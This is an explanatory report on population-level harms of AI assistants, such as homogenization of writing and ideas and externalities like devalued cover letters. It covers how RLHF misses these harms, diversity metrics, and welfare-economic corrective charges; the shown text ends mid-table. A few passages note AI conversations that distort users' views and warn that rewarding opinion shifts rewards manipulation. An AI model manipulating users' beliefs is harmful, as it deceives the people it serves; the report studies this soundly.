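# Rewarding AI systems for population-level effects that are invisible in individual interactions

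## Why approving every conversation does not protect the population

A population-level effect is a change in a whole group of people or texts that nobody can detect from any single interaction. The language models behind chatbots can have such effects, as can the recommender systems that pick which posts and videos people see online. A thousand students' essays may become more alike even as each essay improves. Political camps may grow further apart, or there may be fewer facts that everybody knows, while every user remains content with what the system gave them. Developers train both kinds of system largely on reactions to single items, such as clicks, ratings, or choices between two answers, so the data may contain no trace of a harm that exists only across many people.

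### From ratings to a training objective

The standard method for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce responses that people rate highly. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes its three stages. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A separate model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices. The developers then fine-tune the language model to maximize the reward its responses receive.

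Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the usual construction of a reward model. It takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single score, r(x, y). The probability that a judge prefers response y₁ to response y₂ depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the scores until the choices that the annotators actually made come out as likely as possible. The language model, written π, then learns to maximize

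E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E[r(x, y)] is the average score over prompts and responses. The KL term measures how much π differs from π_ref, the model at the start of this training stage, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized.

RLHF rewards one response at a time. In most reinforcement learning, an action changes the conditions for the next action. For example, when a thermostat switches on a heater, the room is warmer when the thermostat next acts. In RLHF, one prompt and one response make up a complete episode, and the response doesn't affect which prompt comes next. Training recipes have since expanded. As Lambert describes them, the leading models of 2026 go through many rounds of training, some of it on problems with checkable answers, and developers can extend an episode to cover several turns, but the episode still covers only one conversation.

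The score is also limited by what annotators can see. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with the help of about 40 contractors. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that most comparisons were each judged by a single contractor. The contractors did not know the setting in which people would read the answers. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and OpenAI's researchers doubted that the average preference was always the right target in cases of disagreement. The researchers also recognized that the broader population had a stake in the result, but it had no part in the ratings.

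An annotator can tell whether an answer is polite and to the point, and often whether it is accurate, but cannot see how many other people received much the same answer that week. Training that maximizes average approval gives such facts no weight. If most readers like a particular phrasing, this training pushes everyone's answers toward it.

### How a harm escapes every rater

Diversity is the clearest example of a property that belongs to a set and not to its members. In an experiment by Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch, summarized in the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, participants had to invent a toy from a brick and a fan. Nine of those who used ChatGPT independently named their toy the "Build-a-Breeze Castle". A rater who saw the name once would have good reason to approve it, and closer reading would not reveal the problem, which is that eight other people chose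 the same name. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes novelty, which a single artifact can have relative to earlier ones, from diversity, which only a set can have. The paper attributes much of the disagreement over AI and creativity to confusing the two, since a tool can increase one while reducing the other.

The same distinction appears in *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) for websites that people build by describing them to an AI. Homogenization is researchers' term for growing similarity among different people's texts, ideas or opinions. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) found both homogenization and better individual work as more people adopted the same tool.

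A conversation can also harm people outside it. Economists call an action's effect on people who did not choose it an externality. Job applications are one example. In April 2023, the website Freelancer.com gave some of its paying members a button that writes a cover letter to fit the job advertisement. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the effect across more than five million applications. Access to the button made letters fit the advertisements better and seems to have raised a worker's chance of hearing back by about 5%, though that estimate is fragile.

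But employers had learned something from a well-fitted letter partly because it took effort to write. After the launch, the correlation between fit and callbacks fell by 52%, and it also fell for letters written without the tool. Applicants who still wrote their own letters therefore lost much of the benefit of doing so. Employers relied more on workers' past reputation on the site instead, which may favor established workers over newcomers. Cui and colleagues found no evidence of a change in total hiring, so the harm measured so far is to who gets noticed, not to how many people find work. A rater comparing two drafts of one letter would still sensibly pick the better-fitted draft. The textbook remedy for an externality is a charge equal to the harm an action does to others, and a rating includes no such charge.

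Other effects develop over time, as the output of one interaction becomes the input to another. On Artbreeder, a website where people make images by remixing other images, one user's remix can become the next user's raw material. Youngblood and colleagues cite an analysis of 130,882 chains of remixes. People tended to pick simple, familiar images as starting points, although remixes of unusual images went on to be more popular. Each choice was reasonable at the time, but the chains drifted toward recurring themes instead of branching out. Language models are part of a similar loop, since text they generate becomes training data for later models. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) uses the term "accumulative AI risk" for risk that builds up through the repetition, order, persistence or feedback of interactions. Its argument rests on an analogy with social media,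 which is meant to guide where researchers look, not to prove that chatbots work the same way.

These reasons can combine. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, considers a government agency that invites public comments. Each comment that a citizen writes with AI help may be sincere and within the rules, but millions of them swamp the staff, so other citizens wait longer for a hearing. The comments together also make fluent, well-organized prose useless to officials as a sign that the writer knew or cared much about the matter. The AI systems involved can still be "helpful, harmless, and policy-compliant at the interaction level". The draft explains how this process would work but does not measure how far it has gone.

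Ratings also miss slow harm to individual users, which is a different problem from harm to the population. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might distort a user's picture of reality or lead them to act against their own values. Conversations with more potential for this harm received higher approval ratings. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, want researchers to follow changes in users' behavior over long periods. That is the right remedy for this kind of harm, because someone who watches the same person for a year has a fair chance of noticing it. But watching one person would not reveal a change that appears only across a group. In one experiment that Youngblood and colleagues review, individual participants' ideas were about as varied with ChatGPT as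 with a tool that used no AI, while the group's ideas became less varied.

### Direct and social alignment

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that people want it to pursue, but this definition doesn't specify which people. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, therefore distinguish two problems. A system has direct alignment when its goals are consistent with those of its operator, regardless of its effects on everyone else. It has social alignment when its goals are consistent with the broader goals of society, including the welfare of everyone it affects. The two differ because of externalities, which are the system's effects on people other than its operator.

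Korinek and Balwit give the example of Mark, a developer who builds a recommendation model to keep people engaged on a social network. The model succeeds, political polarization rises steeply, and Mark changes nothing. Direct alignment is intact because he got what he wanted, but social alignment has failed. In a variant, the same model does the same damage, but Mark is dismayed. Korinek and Balwit class this version as a failure of direct alignment because Mark gave the system a narrower goal than he had.

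On this view, RLHF is mainly a tool for direct alignment, because it fits a model to the raters, the company that instructs them and the customers who send the prompts. The test for social alignment is whether society would choose the system's balance of good and bad effects. The company would not have to eliminate every side effect, and a system that displaces some jobs may be well worth having. Often, though, society has no settled view. Korinek and Balwit accept this and ask only that a system respect the rankings on which people broadly agree, which leaves many contested questions unanswered.

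Anthropic addresses this gap in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its model to behave. The document asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message, because its answers are "more like policies than individual choices", and warns against "a homogenization of views". This advice may well steer a model toward more balanced answers, but it doesn't quantify the harm of each additional similar answer, so it gives no rule for weighing that harm against approval.

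### Three answers for two groups

This hypothetical example uses invented numbers to illustrate the missing quantities. Users ask an assistant about a contested local policy. Half of them belong to group L and half to group R. The assistant can give answer A, B or C, and users rate each answer from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Rating by L | Rating by R | Average approval | Share of answers so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
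| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 45% |
| B | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 45% |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 10% |

The groups are equal in size, so average approval is (0.90 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.70 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.60 for C. A system that maximizes average approval gives answer A.

That result assumes a reward model that averages ratings. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a model fitted to numerical ratings by least squares recovers the average, whereas the usual training on pairwise choices ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an answer wins. If each user always picks the answer they rate higher, B wins 75% of its comparisons with the other two answers, A wins 50% and C 25%, so B ranks first. The winner therefore depends on how judgments are combined, even before any population-level effect is considered.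 Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that standard RLHF largely avoids the question of how to combine judgments, and *Hidden Consensus* (2026) draws on earlier work that treats it as a normative choice.

Some of the information that the average leaves out is present in the ratings. L rates A 0.40 higher than R does, while the two groups agree on B and C. The average would still be 0.70 if both groups had rated A at 0.70. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found a similar problem in real reward models, which scored two responses about as far apart when annotators disagreed over them as when they agreed. A bridging score, which is high when people who usually disagree both approve of an item, would use the information that averaging discards.

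The ratings don't capture effects on the population. Answer A would score 0.70 whether it had accounted for 5% or 95% of past answers. The table also omits residents who never consult the assistant but will live under the policy, and how L and R will regard each other after a year in which the assistant gave everyone the answer that L prefers.

The penalty for straying from the starting model slows the shift toward A but does not stop it. Suppose the starting model gives the answers in the proportions of the last column and β is 0.1. The best mix under the training formula multiplies each starting share by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The result is about 59% A, 36% B and 5% C, so C, the rarest answer, loses half its share. That may or may not be a loss to anyone, since C could be a neglected point of view or could be rare because it is wrong.

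Anyone who wants a training objective to count such effects has several tasks, each dependent on the ones before it. They first have to measure the effect, such as how alike the answers have become or how far apart the two groups now stand. Then they have to value it, because a gain in diversity usually lowers approval and someone must decide how much approval to give up. Welfare economics is a natural source of methods for this. Training rewards single answers, so they next have to assign each answer its share of the joint result. They must also allow for strategic ratings. Members of R who understood the averaging rule could rate answer A 0.35 instead of 0.50, which would lower its average to 0.625, below B. Mechanism design addresses this problem by studying rules under which self-interested people produce a good joint outcome. Even a rule that works in theory has to be tested among people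 who talk to one another. Last, someone has to guard the objective against misuse, because whoever sets the target decides which direction is good for a population's opinions, and rewarding a system for moving opinions in that direction also rewards it for manipulating people.

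## Measuring homogenization across users

Homogenization is a good effect to measure first because researchers can compare texts that people write with and without AI. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews evidence that AI reduces variety in language, perspective and reasoning. A measure that detects one of these losses may miss another, since essays can be similar in style but argue for different positions.

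### From pairs of texts to one number

Collective diversity is the average dissimilarity between two items drawn at random from everything a population produced. Let k(o, o′) be the similarity of two items, from 0 for items with nothing in common to 1 for identical ones. The diversity of a collection O is then

D(O) = E[1 − k(o, o′)]

where E is the average over random pairs.

The simplest similarity function gives 1 to two items of the same type and 0 to any other pair. D is then the probability that two random items differ, a quantity known as the Gini–Simpson index. If type i makes up a share pᵢ of the collection, two draws match with probability Σpᵢ², so

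D = 1 − Σpᵢ²

In the contested local policy example, the assistant has so far given answers A, B and C 45%, 45% and 10% of the time, so the index is 1 − (0.45² + 0.45² + 0.10²) = 0.585. Training with the usual penalty shifts these proportions to about 59%, 36% and 5%, which lowers the index to about 0.52. If everybody received answer A, the index would be 0. Across these three cases, average approval rises only from 0.668 to 0.677 to 0.70.

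Exact matching works for a short list of possible answers. It fails for essays, since no two are identical, and it treats every difference as equally large. If answers B and C recommend nearly the same policy, with a similarity of 0.8, accounting for that similarity lowers the measured diversity of the original mix from 0.585 to 0.513.

For free text, researchers usually take similarities from embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Treating each list as an arrow, one can use the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when the texts are unrelated. A Gaussian function of the distance between the lists also works:

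k(o, o′) = exp(−distance² / σ²)

The constant σ sets how far apart two texts must be to count as dissimilar. Manh Hung Nguyen and colleagues, in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, set it to the median distance between texts in the same domain, so two texts at that distance have a similarity of about 0.37. Another value of σ would change every diversity score. Studies therefore often report diversity as a fraction of what people achieve without AI, and scores from studies with different methods are not comparable.

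### How the loss grows with adoption

The adoption rate, x, is the share of a population that uses a given AI system for a task. Nguyen and colleagues show that diversity at any adoption rate can be calculated from three quantities measurable in a small experiment. D_H is the diversity of texts that people write alone, D_AI is the diversity of texts that people write with the system, and D_cross is the average dissimilarity between a text written alone and one written with the system.

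To derive the formula, draw two texts at random. The probability that both writers worked alone is (1 − x)², and such a pair has an average dissimilarity of D_H. The probability that both used AI is x², with an average dissimilarity of D_AI. The remaining pairs contain one text of each origin. Their probability is 2x(1 − x), since either text can come first, and their average dissimilarity is D_cross. Adding the three cases gives

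D(x) = (1 − x)² · D_H + x² · D_AI + 2x(1 − x) · D_cross

Each text has its own quality, so average quality has no such squared terms. It equals (1 − x) times the average quality of unaided work plus x times the average quality of AI-assisted work, so it changes linearly with x.

Suppose D_H is 0.80, D_AI is 0.30 and D_cross is 0.75. A company tests its writing assistant on 10% of users and extrapolates linearly from the result.

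| Adoption | Actual diversity | Straight-line forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 10% | 0.786 | 0.786 |
| 50% | 0.650 | 0.730 |
| 100% | 0.300 | 0.660 |

The company sees a loss of 0.014 in the pilot and forecasts a loss of 0.14 at full adoption. The true loss is 0.50, more than three times the forecast. The same method would correctly forecast the gain in average quality.

Collecting the terms shows where the error comes from:

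D(x) = D_H + 2(D_cross − D_H)x + (D_H + D_AI − 2D_cross)x²

With these numbers, D(x) = 0.80 − 0.10x − 0.40x². The similarity among AI-assisted texts affects only the squared term. At 10% adoption, one pair in a hundred consists of two AI-assisted texts, so their similarity barely affects D(x).

A pilot can even show a gain in diversity if AI-assisted texts differ more from human texts than human texts differ from one another. With D_cross at 0.85, for example, diversity rises to 0.804 at 10% adoption but falls to 0.30 at full adoption. For exact matching and for the Gaussian function, the coefficient of x² is never positive, so apart from sampling error, a linear extrapolation from a small pilot is either accurate or overestimates diversity. The company could avoid this mistake without adding users by comparing the AI-assisted texts in its pilot with one another, which measures D_AI directly.

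The formula assumes that each group's texts stay the same as adoption grows. If people who write alone begin to imitate the AI prose they read, D_H falls too, and the true loss could exceed the forecast.

### Experiments with writers

Much of this research starts from *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024). In an online experiment, some short-story writers received ideas from a language model and others did not. Six hundred readers then made 3,519 evaluations of 293 stories. They found the stories with AI ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and less creative writers gained the most. But those stories were also more similar to one another. Because the experiment only compared writers with and without access to AI ideas, it shows that an effect exists but not how the effect grows as more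 people adopt the tool.

Nguyen and colleagues designed their study to fill that gap. Four of their tasks required a scientific hypothesis, such as why the stars might be disappearing one by one, and four required a story of three to five sentences containing three given words. They compared eleven ways of working, from writing alone to copying the AI's answer, and collected about 50 texts for each combination of task and way of working, or 2,200 hypotheses and 2,200 stories. Other participants judged whether each text was usable and how creative it was. They measured effort by how long each writer took.

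Copying the output of a single model raised average quality the most and saved the most effort, but it reduced diversity the most. Diversity fell less when people edited an AI draft or had the AI finish their own draft, though at full adoption both groups' texts were still less diverse than those of people working alone. Having the AI finish a human draft produced better texts than having people finish an AI draft, but it saved hardly any time.

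Two changes preserved more diversity. The first was to use the AI earlier, only to supply ideas of a few words, and have people write the text. Compared with the work of people alone, the resulting hypotheses were more diverse and the stories were only slightly less diverse. The second was to replace the single model with a mixture of five models, each prompted to write from the perspective of a randomly chosen persona, such as a fan of crime novels. The table shows the change in diversity at full adoption, as a fraction of the diversity of people working alone.

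| Way of working | Hypotheses | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| People copy the AI's text | +0.44 | +0.46 |
| People draft, AI finishes | +0.14 | +0.18 |
| People supply ideas, AI writes | +0.13 | +0.18 |
| AI drafts, people finish | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| AI supplies ideas, people write | −0.02 | +0.08 |

The mixture helps most where people copy the AI's words unchanged, because the texts people wrote themselves had lost little diversity. Among the copied texts, personas alone accounted for more than half of the gain, so a company with only one model could probably get much of the benefit by using personas.

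In these experiments, the researchers simulated adoption by mixing texts from the different groups. Real users choose whether to accept help, and those who accept it may differ from those who decline. To check this, the researchers ran another study with GPT-5.4 in which participants decided whether to use the AI. Half of those who could copy its answer did so. The diversity of the whole group was 0.84 times the human-only level, almost exactly the 0.83 that mixing predicted. The prediction for quality was less accurate, at 1.31 times the human-only level compared with an actual 1.24.

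The result at 50% also fits the curve. In another of the team's studies with GPT-5.4, on two of the same four tasks, copied answers alone were 0.33 times as diverse as human-only answers. If diversity fell linearly from 1 to 0.33, it would be about 0.67 at half adoption, well below the observed 0.84. Much of the diversity is therefore lost late, as the last users adopt the tool.

Nguyen and colleagues then tried to predict the curve for a way of working that they had left out of the data. A forecast based on the adoption rate and the diversity of human-only texts had an average error of 0.031. Adding the diversity of the AI's own output and its distance from human texts reduced the error to 0.022. The best forecast, with an error of 0.016, also included the AI's influence, meaning how far the finished texts move from what people write alone toward what the AI writes alone. In this model,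 halving the AI's influence has the same effect as halving the number of users. The forecasts have been accurate only within the same two domains, and a developer would still need human-only texts for each new task.

Another large experiment seems at first to contradict the finding that AI ideas are harmless. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked 644 people to invent and explain metaphors for experiences such as a boring class. Some worked alone, some received five suggested metaphors with explanations from GPT-4o, and some invented their own metaphor and received help only with the explanation. The researchers measured how similar each metaphor was to the average of the others, so a higher value means less diversity. Suggested metaphors raised similarity by 0.036, from about 0.42 among native English speakers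 working alone. Help with explanations barely changed it.

The difference probably arises because "idea" means different things in the two experiments. Nguyen and colleagues' participants received a short phrase and had to turn it into a hypothesis or story. Dong and Yakura's participants received finished metaphors that they could submit unchanged, which is closer to copying. Both results are consistent with diversity falling as the AI determines more of the finished work.

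The metaphor experiment also shows why writers might choose AI suggestions despite the collective harm. Independent readers gave metaphors written with AI suggestions higher average ratings for aptness and explanation. Non-native speakers working alone produced a more varied set of metaphors than native speakers, but this advantage was no longer detectable with AI suggestions. It is uncertain whether the AI removed it, because the test for whether the two groups responded differently to AI was not statistically significant.

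### When the opinion changes too

Homogenization can also affect what people argue. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and 55 to have access to GPT-4o mini, which they could use as much or as little as they liked. The researchers classed 27 of the 55 as heavy users and the rest as light users or non-users. The proportion of essays that took neither side was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the group without AI. Heavy users found their essays less creative and less in their own voice but were about as satisfied with them, so satisfaction ratings would not have revealed the change.

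The size of the effect is uncertain. Access to the AI was random, but participants chose how heavily to use it, and people without a firm opinion may be the most willing to let it write for them. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who did not would avoid that problem. The paper also gives two p-values for the result, 0.017 and below 0.036, though both are below the usual threshold of 0.05.

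The language model GPT-4o classified the essays as neutral or not. It comes from the same family as the model that helped write them, and it might mistake a formal, balanced tone for neutrality even when the writer reaches a conclusion. Human readers who did not know how each essay was written could check its classifications.

Diversity can increase even as essays become more neutral. If a population is split evenly between two sides, its Gini–Simpson index is 0.50. If a fifth of each side moves to a neutral position, the index rises to 0.64. A system could shift everyone's opinions in one direction while a diversity measure improves, so anyone who cares about the direction has to measure it separately.

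A second part of the study avoids self-selection. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays on self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT, and compared the students' own revisions after expert feedback with revisions of the same drafts by three language models. The students made small changes in many directions, while the models made larger changes that moved the essays in a common direction, into a region of the embedding space that no human essay occupied. Asking for minimal edits did not prevent this. Texts like these, far from human writing but close to one another, can make a small pilot look harmless.

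### The Artificial Hivemind dispute

Some studies measure what writers produce with AI. Others sample the models directly, which is much cheaper and shows how similar people's writing would be if everyone copied the models' answers. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended questions that real users had asked a chatbot. They sampled 50 answers to each of 100 of these questions from more than 70 models each, then compared the answers' embeddings.

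Answers from the same model were very similar. In 79% of cases, the average cosine similarity among a model's 50 answers to a question exceeded 0.8. Answers from different companies' models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. By comparison, answers to different questions had similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2. In the best-known example, 25 models responded to a request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional map, their answers formed a large cluster around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

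Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) recomputed these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, partly from answers that the original team shared. Their main objection is that the reference pairs texts with almost nothing in common, such as a paragraph about a new religion and one about oxygen in the atmosphere. Any two sensible answers to one question will look similar by comparison. A fairer reference is a pair of answers to the same question that use different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

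Schaeffer and colleagues identified pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same question, first by grouping the embeddings and then by having a language model label each answer's idea. The median similarity of these pairs was about 0.72 with the first method and 0.70 with the second, compared with 0.11 for answers to unrelated questions. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs had a similarity above 0.8. The lowest average similarities that Jiang and colleagues found between models are therefore about what one would expect from answers that share only a question.

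Part of the effect remains with the stricter reference. In the original data, 61% of all pairs of answers to the same question had a similarity above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate among pairs with different ideas. The stricter reference may also remove some real homogenization because it consists of model answers, which already include the similarity due to any style that all models share.

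The evidence for two clusters of metaphors is weaker, but the answers still show little variety. Of the answers that the original team shared, which came from 43 models, 90.2% compared time to a river and only 3.3% involved weaving. The rest were scattered over many other comparisons. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the answers are concentrated but dispute that they form two groups. They also point out that nobody had asked people the same question. The river is an ancient metaphor for time, so a model that uses it constantly might simply resemble the human writing it was trained on.

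*Artificial Hivemind* words its claims differently across versions. Schaeffer and colleagues quote a conclusion that the remedy must come from training. A milder version calls training one part of a broader approach and describes the unrelated answers as only a reference for scale.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) provides evidence that does not depend on embeddings. Parikh asked 105 models to name one member of each of 95 categories and, in a separate prompt, to pick any word. Each model received each of the 96 prompts eight times. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, so the Gini–Simpson index for that category was below 0.10. For 28 of the 96 prompts, a single answer made up at least 80% of the responses. When asked for any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

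In 18 of the 20 categories for which there are records of what people say when asked for examples, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's. This is the human comparison missing from the Hivemind dispute, although only for one-word answers. Together, the studies are good evidence that language models converge more than people do, but how much more they converge in essays or advice is still unknown.

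Parikh also examined three families of open models whose developers had released versions from successive stages of training. The models moved most toward the common answers during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example responses, and changed little in later stages. If a model has already converged when RLHF begins, the penalty for straying from the starting model discourages training from undoing the convergence.

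### Choices that create or hide an effect

Measuring homogenization requires a baseline. A weak baseline can create an effect, as the comparison with unrelated questions did, and a contaminated one can hide an effect. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three of the questions online, but suspected that language models had written most of the responses. Such responses would make people look as uniform as the models. Essays from before ChatGPT avoid this problem but cover only the topics people happened to write about. Dong and Yakura watched for participants who left the survey window and ended 24 sessions in the group without AI. They also simulated participants by giving language models each real participant's background. The best simulation reached only 75.3% of the diversity of people who wrote without AI, so using simulated writers would set the baseline for diversity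 too low.

The choice of text to embed can reverse a finding. Dong and Yakura's main analysis found no harm from AI help with explanations, but it covered only the metaphors, which the AI had not touched. When they embedded metaphor and explanation together, the group with this help was significantly more uniform than people working alone, because the wording had converged even though the ideas stayed varied. Length and layout can also make a model's content look more unusual than it is. In a pilot by Parikh, an embedding measure ranked ERNIE 4.5 as the most unusual model in content, but its answers were unusually wordy. With one-word answers, it was among the more conventional models.

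The choice of prompts affects measured homogenization just as much. In Parikh's survey, the most common answer made up 99% of responses for deserts ("Sahara") but 23% for virtues. A researcher could therefore report near-total uniformity or healthy variety by choosing different categories. Metaphors about time were a favorable example for the Hivemind claim because time was one of the least diverse of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

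Small changes in prompt wording also affect the results. Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to avoid clichés or to depart from the metaphor most models would choose. The diversity of the embeddings rose, and under the most effective wordings, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and the labeling model could not classify around 40% of the answers, twice as many as before. Measuring only the embeddings would have made the changes look more successful.

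Human judges can check these measures. Nguyen and colleagues gave three people batches of 20 hypotheses, without saying where they came from, and asked them to group the ones that expressed the same idea. The judges found an average of 7.5 groups in batches by people writing alone and 1.8 in batches of copied AI answers. Across ten batches, the number of groups correlated at 0.98 with the embedding measure. A simpler measure, the proportion of two-word sequences that were unique, ranked the batches differently, with a rank correlation of 0.39.

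This supports using embeddings for short hypotheses, but ten batches from two tasks cannot show that embeddings work for essays or political advice. Judges' instructions also limit what they can find. People who group texts by idea will overlook a shared tone, and their count depends on how finely they divide the ideas. Judges also cannot read millions of conversations, so a training objective would have to rely on an automatic measure, with human judges checking samples from each kind of task it applies to.

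## The welfare-economic approach to harm that falls on others

A diversity score measures how much variety a population has lost, but not how much approval is worth giving up to restore it. Welfare economics handles such trade-offs by expressing every effect as a gain or loss to somebody and combining these into one number, using a rule called a social welfare function.

### Three ways to combine people's interests

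The simplest rule adds up everyone's welfare. In the contested local policy example, groups L and R are the same size, so this rule ranks the answers by average approval, and answer A (0.70) ranks above answer B (0.65).

A weighted sum counts some people's gains more than others', perhaps because those people are poorer. If L's ratings have weight w and R's have weight 1 − w, answer A scores 0.50 + 0.40w. Both groups rate B at 0.65, so it scores 0.65 whatever the weights. B therefore scores higher than A when R's weight exceeds 0.625.

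A worst-off-first rule ranks options only by the welfare of whoever ends up worst off. Answer A leaves R at 0.50 and answer B leaves everyone at 0.65, so B ranks higher again.

Data cannot show which rule is right. If welfare is summed, small gains to many people can justify a serious loss to a few. Under the worst-off-first rule, sparing one badly off person a tiny loss takes priority over a large gain for thousands. Economists who study externalities usually start from the sum and treat fairness separately.

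They also don't expect anyone to calculate the sum for every transaction, because prices can largely replace that calculation. Under the first welfare theorem, competitive markets reach an outcome in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) lists the theorem's conditions, one of which is that there are no externalities, meaning unpriced effects of people's actions on others.

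### A charge equal to the harm

The economist Arthur Pigou studied cases such as factory smoke, where the owner does not bear all the harm. Suppose an action is worth v to the person who takes it and does h of harm in total to everyone else. Total welfare rises if v − h is positive, but the person will act whenever v is positive. With a corrective charge of t, the person acts only if v − t is positive, so if t equals h, the person acts exactly when doing so raises total welfare.

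An AI system in training pays no money, but developers can subtract the same amount from its reward. For a prompt x and a response y, the corrected reward is

R(x, y) = v(x, y) − h(x, y)

or value to the user minus harm to everyone else. In the policy example, A's average approval is 0.05 higher than B's. If giving answer A does at least 0.05 more harm to others than giving answer B, A loses its lead. A developer would not need to know the exact harm to choose between them, only which side of 0.05 the difference falls on.

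A larger example shows how a harm can be too small for anyone to notice and still outweigh the benefit. One use of an assistant gives its user 3 and costs each of 1,000 people 0.005. The user gains 2.995 after bearing their own share of the cost, and this is true whatever the others do, so everyone has a reason to use the assistant. If all 1,000 people use it once, each gains 3 and loses 1,000 × 0.005 = 5. Everyone ends up 2 worse off. A charge of 5 per use makes each user face the loss when deciding. (The exact harm to others is 4.995, since the user is one of the 1,000.)

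A charge can also do better than a ban. Suppose 800 of the uses are worth 2 each and the other 200 are worth 7 each, so the average is still 3, and the population gets the revenue back.

| Policy | Uses | Value to users | Harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 | −2,000 |
| Charge of 1.50 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 | −2,000 |
| Charge of 5 | 200 | 1,400 | 1,000 | +400 |
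| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The charge of 1.50 changes nothing because every use is worth more than that. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states more generally that if a tax underestimates the harm, part of the externality remains unpriced.

With homogenization, each further use does more harm as adoption rises, whereas these examples assume that every use does the same harm. In the earlier example of a writing assistant, diversity at adoption rate x was 0.80 − 0.10x − 0.40x², so the loss from a small further increase in adoption is proportional to 0.10 + 0.80x. That loss is nine times as large at full adoption as at the start. A company that set its charge during a pilot would have to keep raising it as adoption grew. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) similarly concludes that the efficient tax on each item of AI-generated content rises as the market becomes more cluttered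 and as buyers find it harder to tell good work from noise.

### How better advice can erode shared knowledge

Applying this approach requires working out where the harm comes from. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) derive a harm that falls on others from people's reasons for learning. In their model, each person makes one guess about something that matters to everybody, such as how a disease works, and another about their own situation, such as a particular patient's symptoms. A guess is right if it falls within one unit of the truth. Being right only about one's own situation is worth nothing. For example, a doctor who sees the symptoms but doesn't understand the disease cannot treat it.

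Learning can help both the learner and other people. A software engineer who tracks down a rare bug fixes their own system, and could help many later developers by writing up the solution on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. In the model, effort gives people a private signal about their own situation and produces a thin public signal about the general question. The community pools the public signals and passes them to the next generation. Each person's contribution is too small to affect the pool noticeably, so people ignore it when they decide how much effort to make.

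AI advice enters the model as a free signal about the person's own situation. Precision, the inverse of variance, measures how much people know. Precision about one's own situation is

C = c₀ + λe + a

where c₀ is what a person knows without trying, e is effort, λ is how much effort teaches, and a is the accuracy of the advice. Let K be the precision of general knowledge and P(p) the probability of a right guess at precision p. The errors follow a normal distribution, so P(p) = 2Φ(√p) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Expected welfare is then

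U = v_G · P(K) + v_B · P(K) · P(C) − e^α / α

Here v_G is the value of being right only about the general question, v_B is the extra value of being right about both, and the last term is the cost of effort. People increase their effort until its marginal cost equals its marginal benefit:

e^(α−1) = v_B · λ · P(K) · P′(C)

General knowledge and effort are complements, since a larger K raises the right-hand side. Advice substitutes for effort because it raises C, and the slope P′(C) is lower when C is higher. Someone who already knows their situation well gains little from studying it further.

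General knowledge also goes out of date as new diseases and new financial products appear. From one generation to the next, it follows

1/K_next = 1/(K + μNe) + d

where N is the size of the community that shares what it learns, μ is how much a unit of effort adds to the pool, and d is the uncertainty that change adds in each generation. If effort falls, less new knowledge arrives to replace what has become obsolete.

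The table shows the long-run solution of these equations for the illustrative values α = 2, v_B = 1, v_G = 0, c₀ = λ = d = 1 and μN = 10.

| Accuracy of advice | Effort | Right about general question | Right about own situation | Long-run welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
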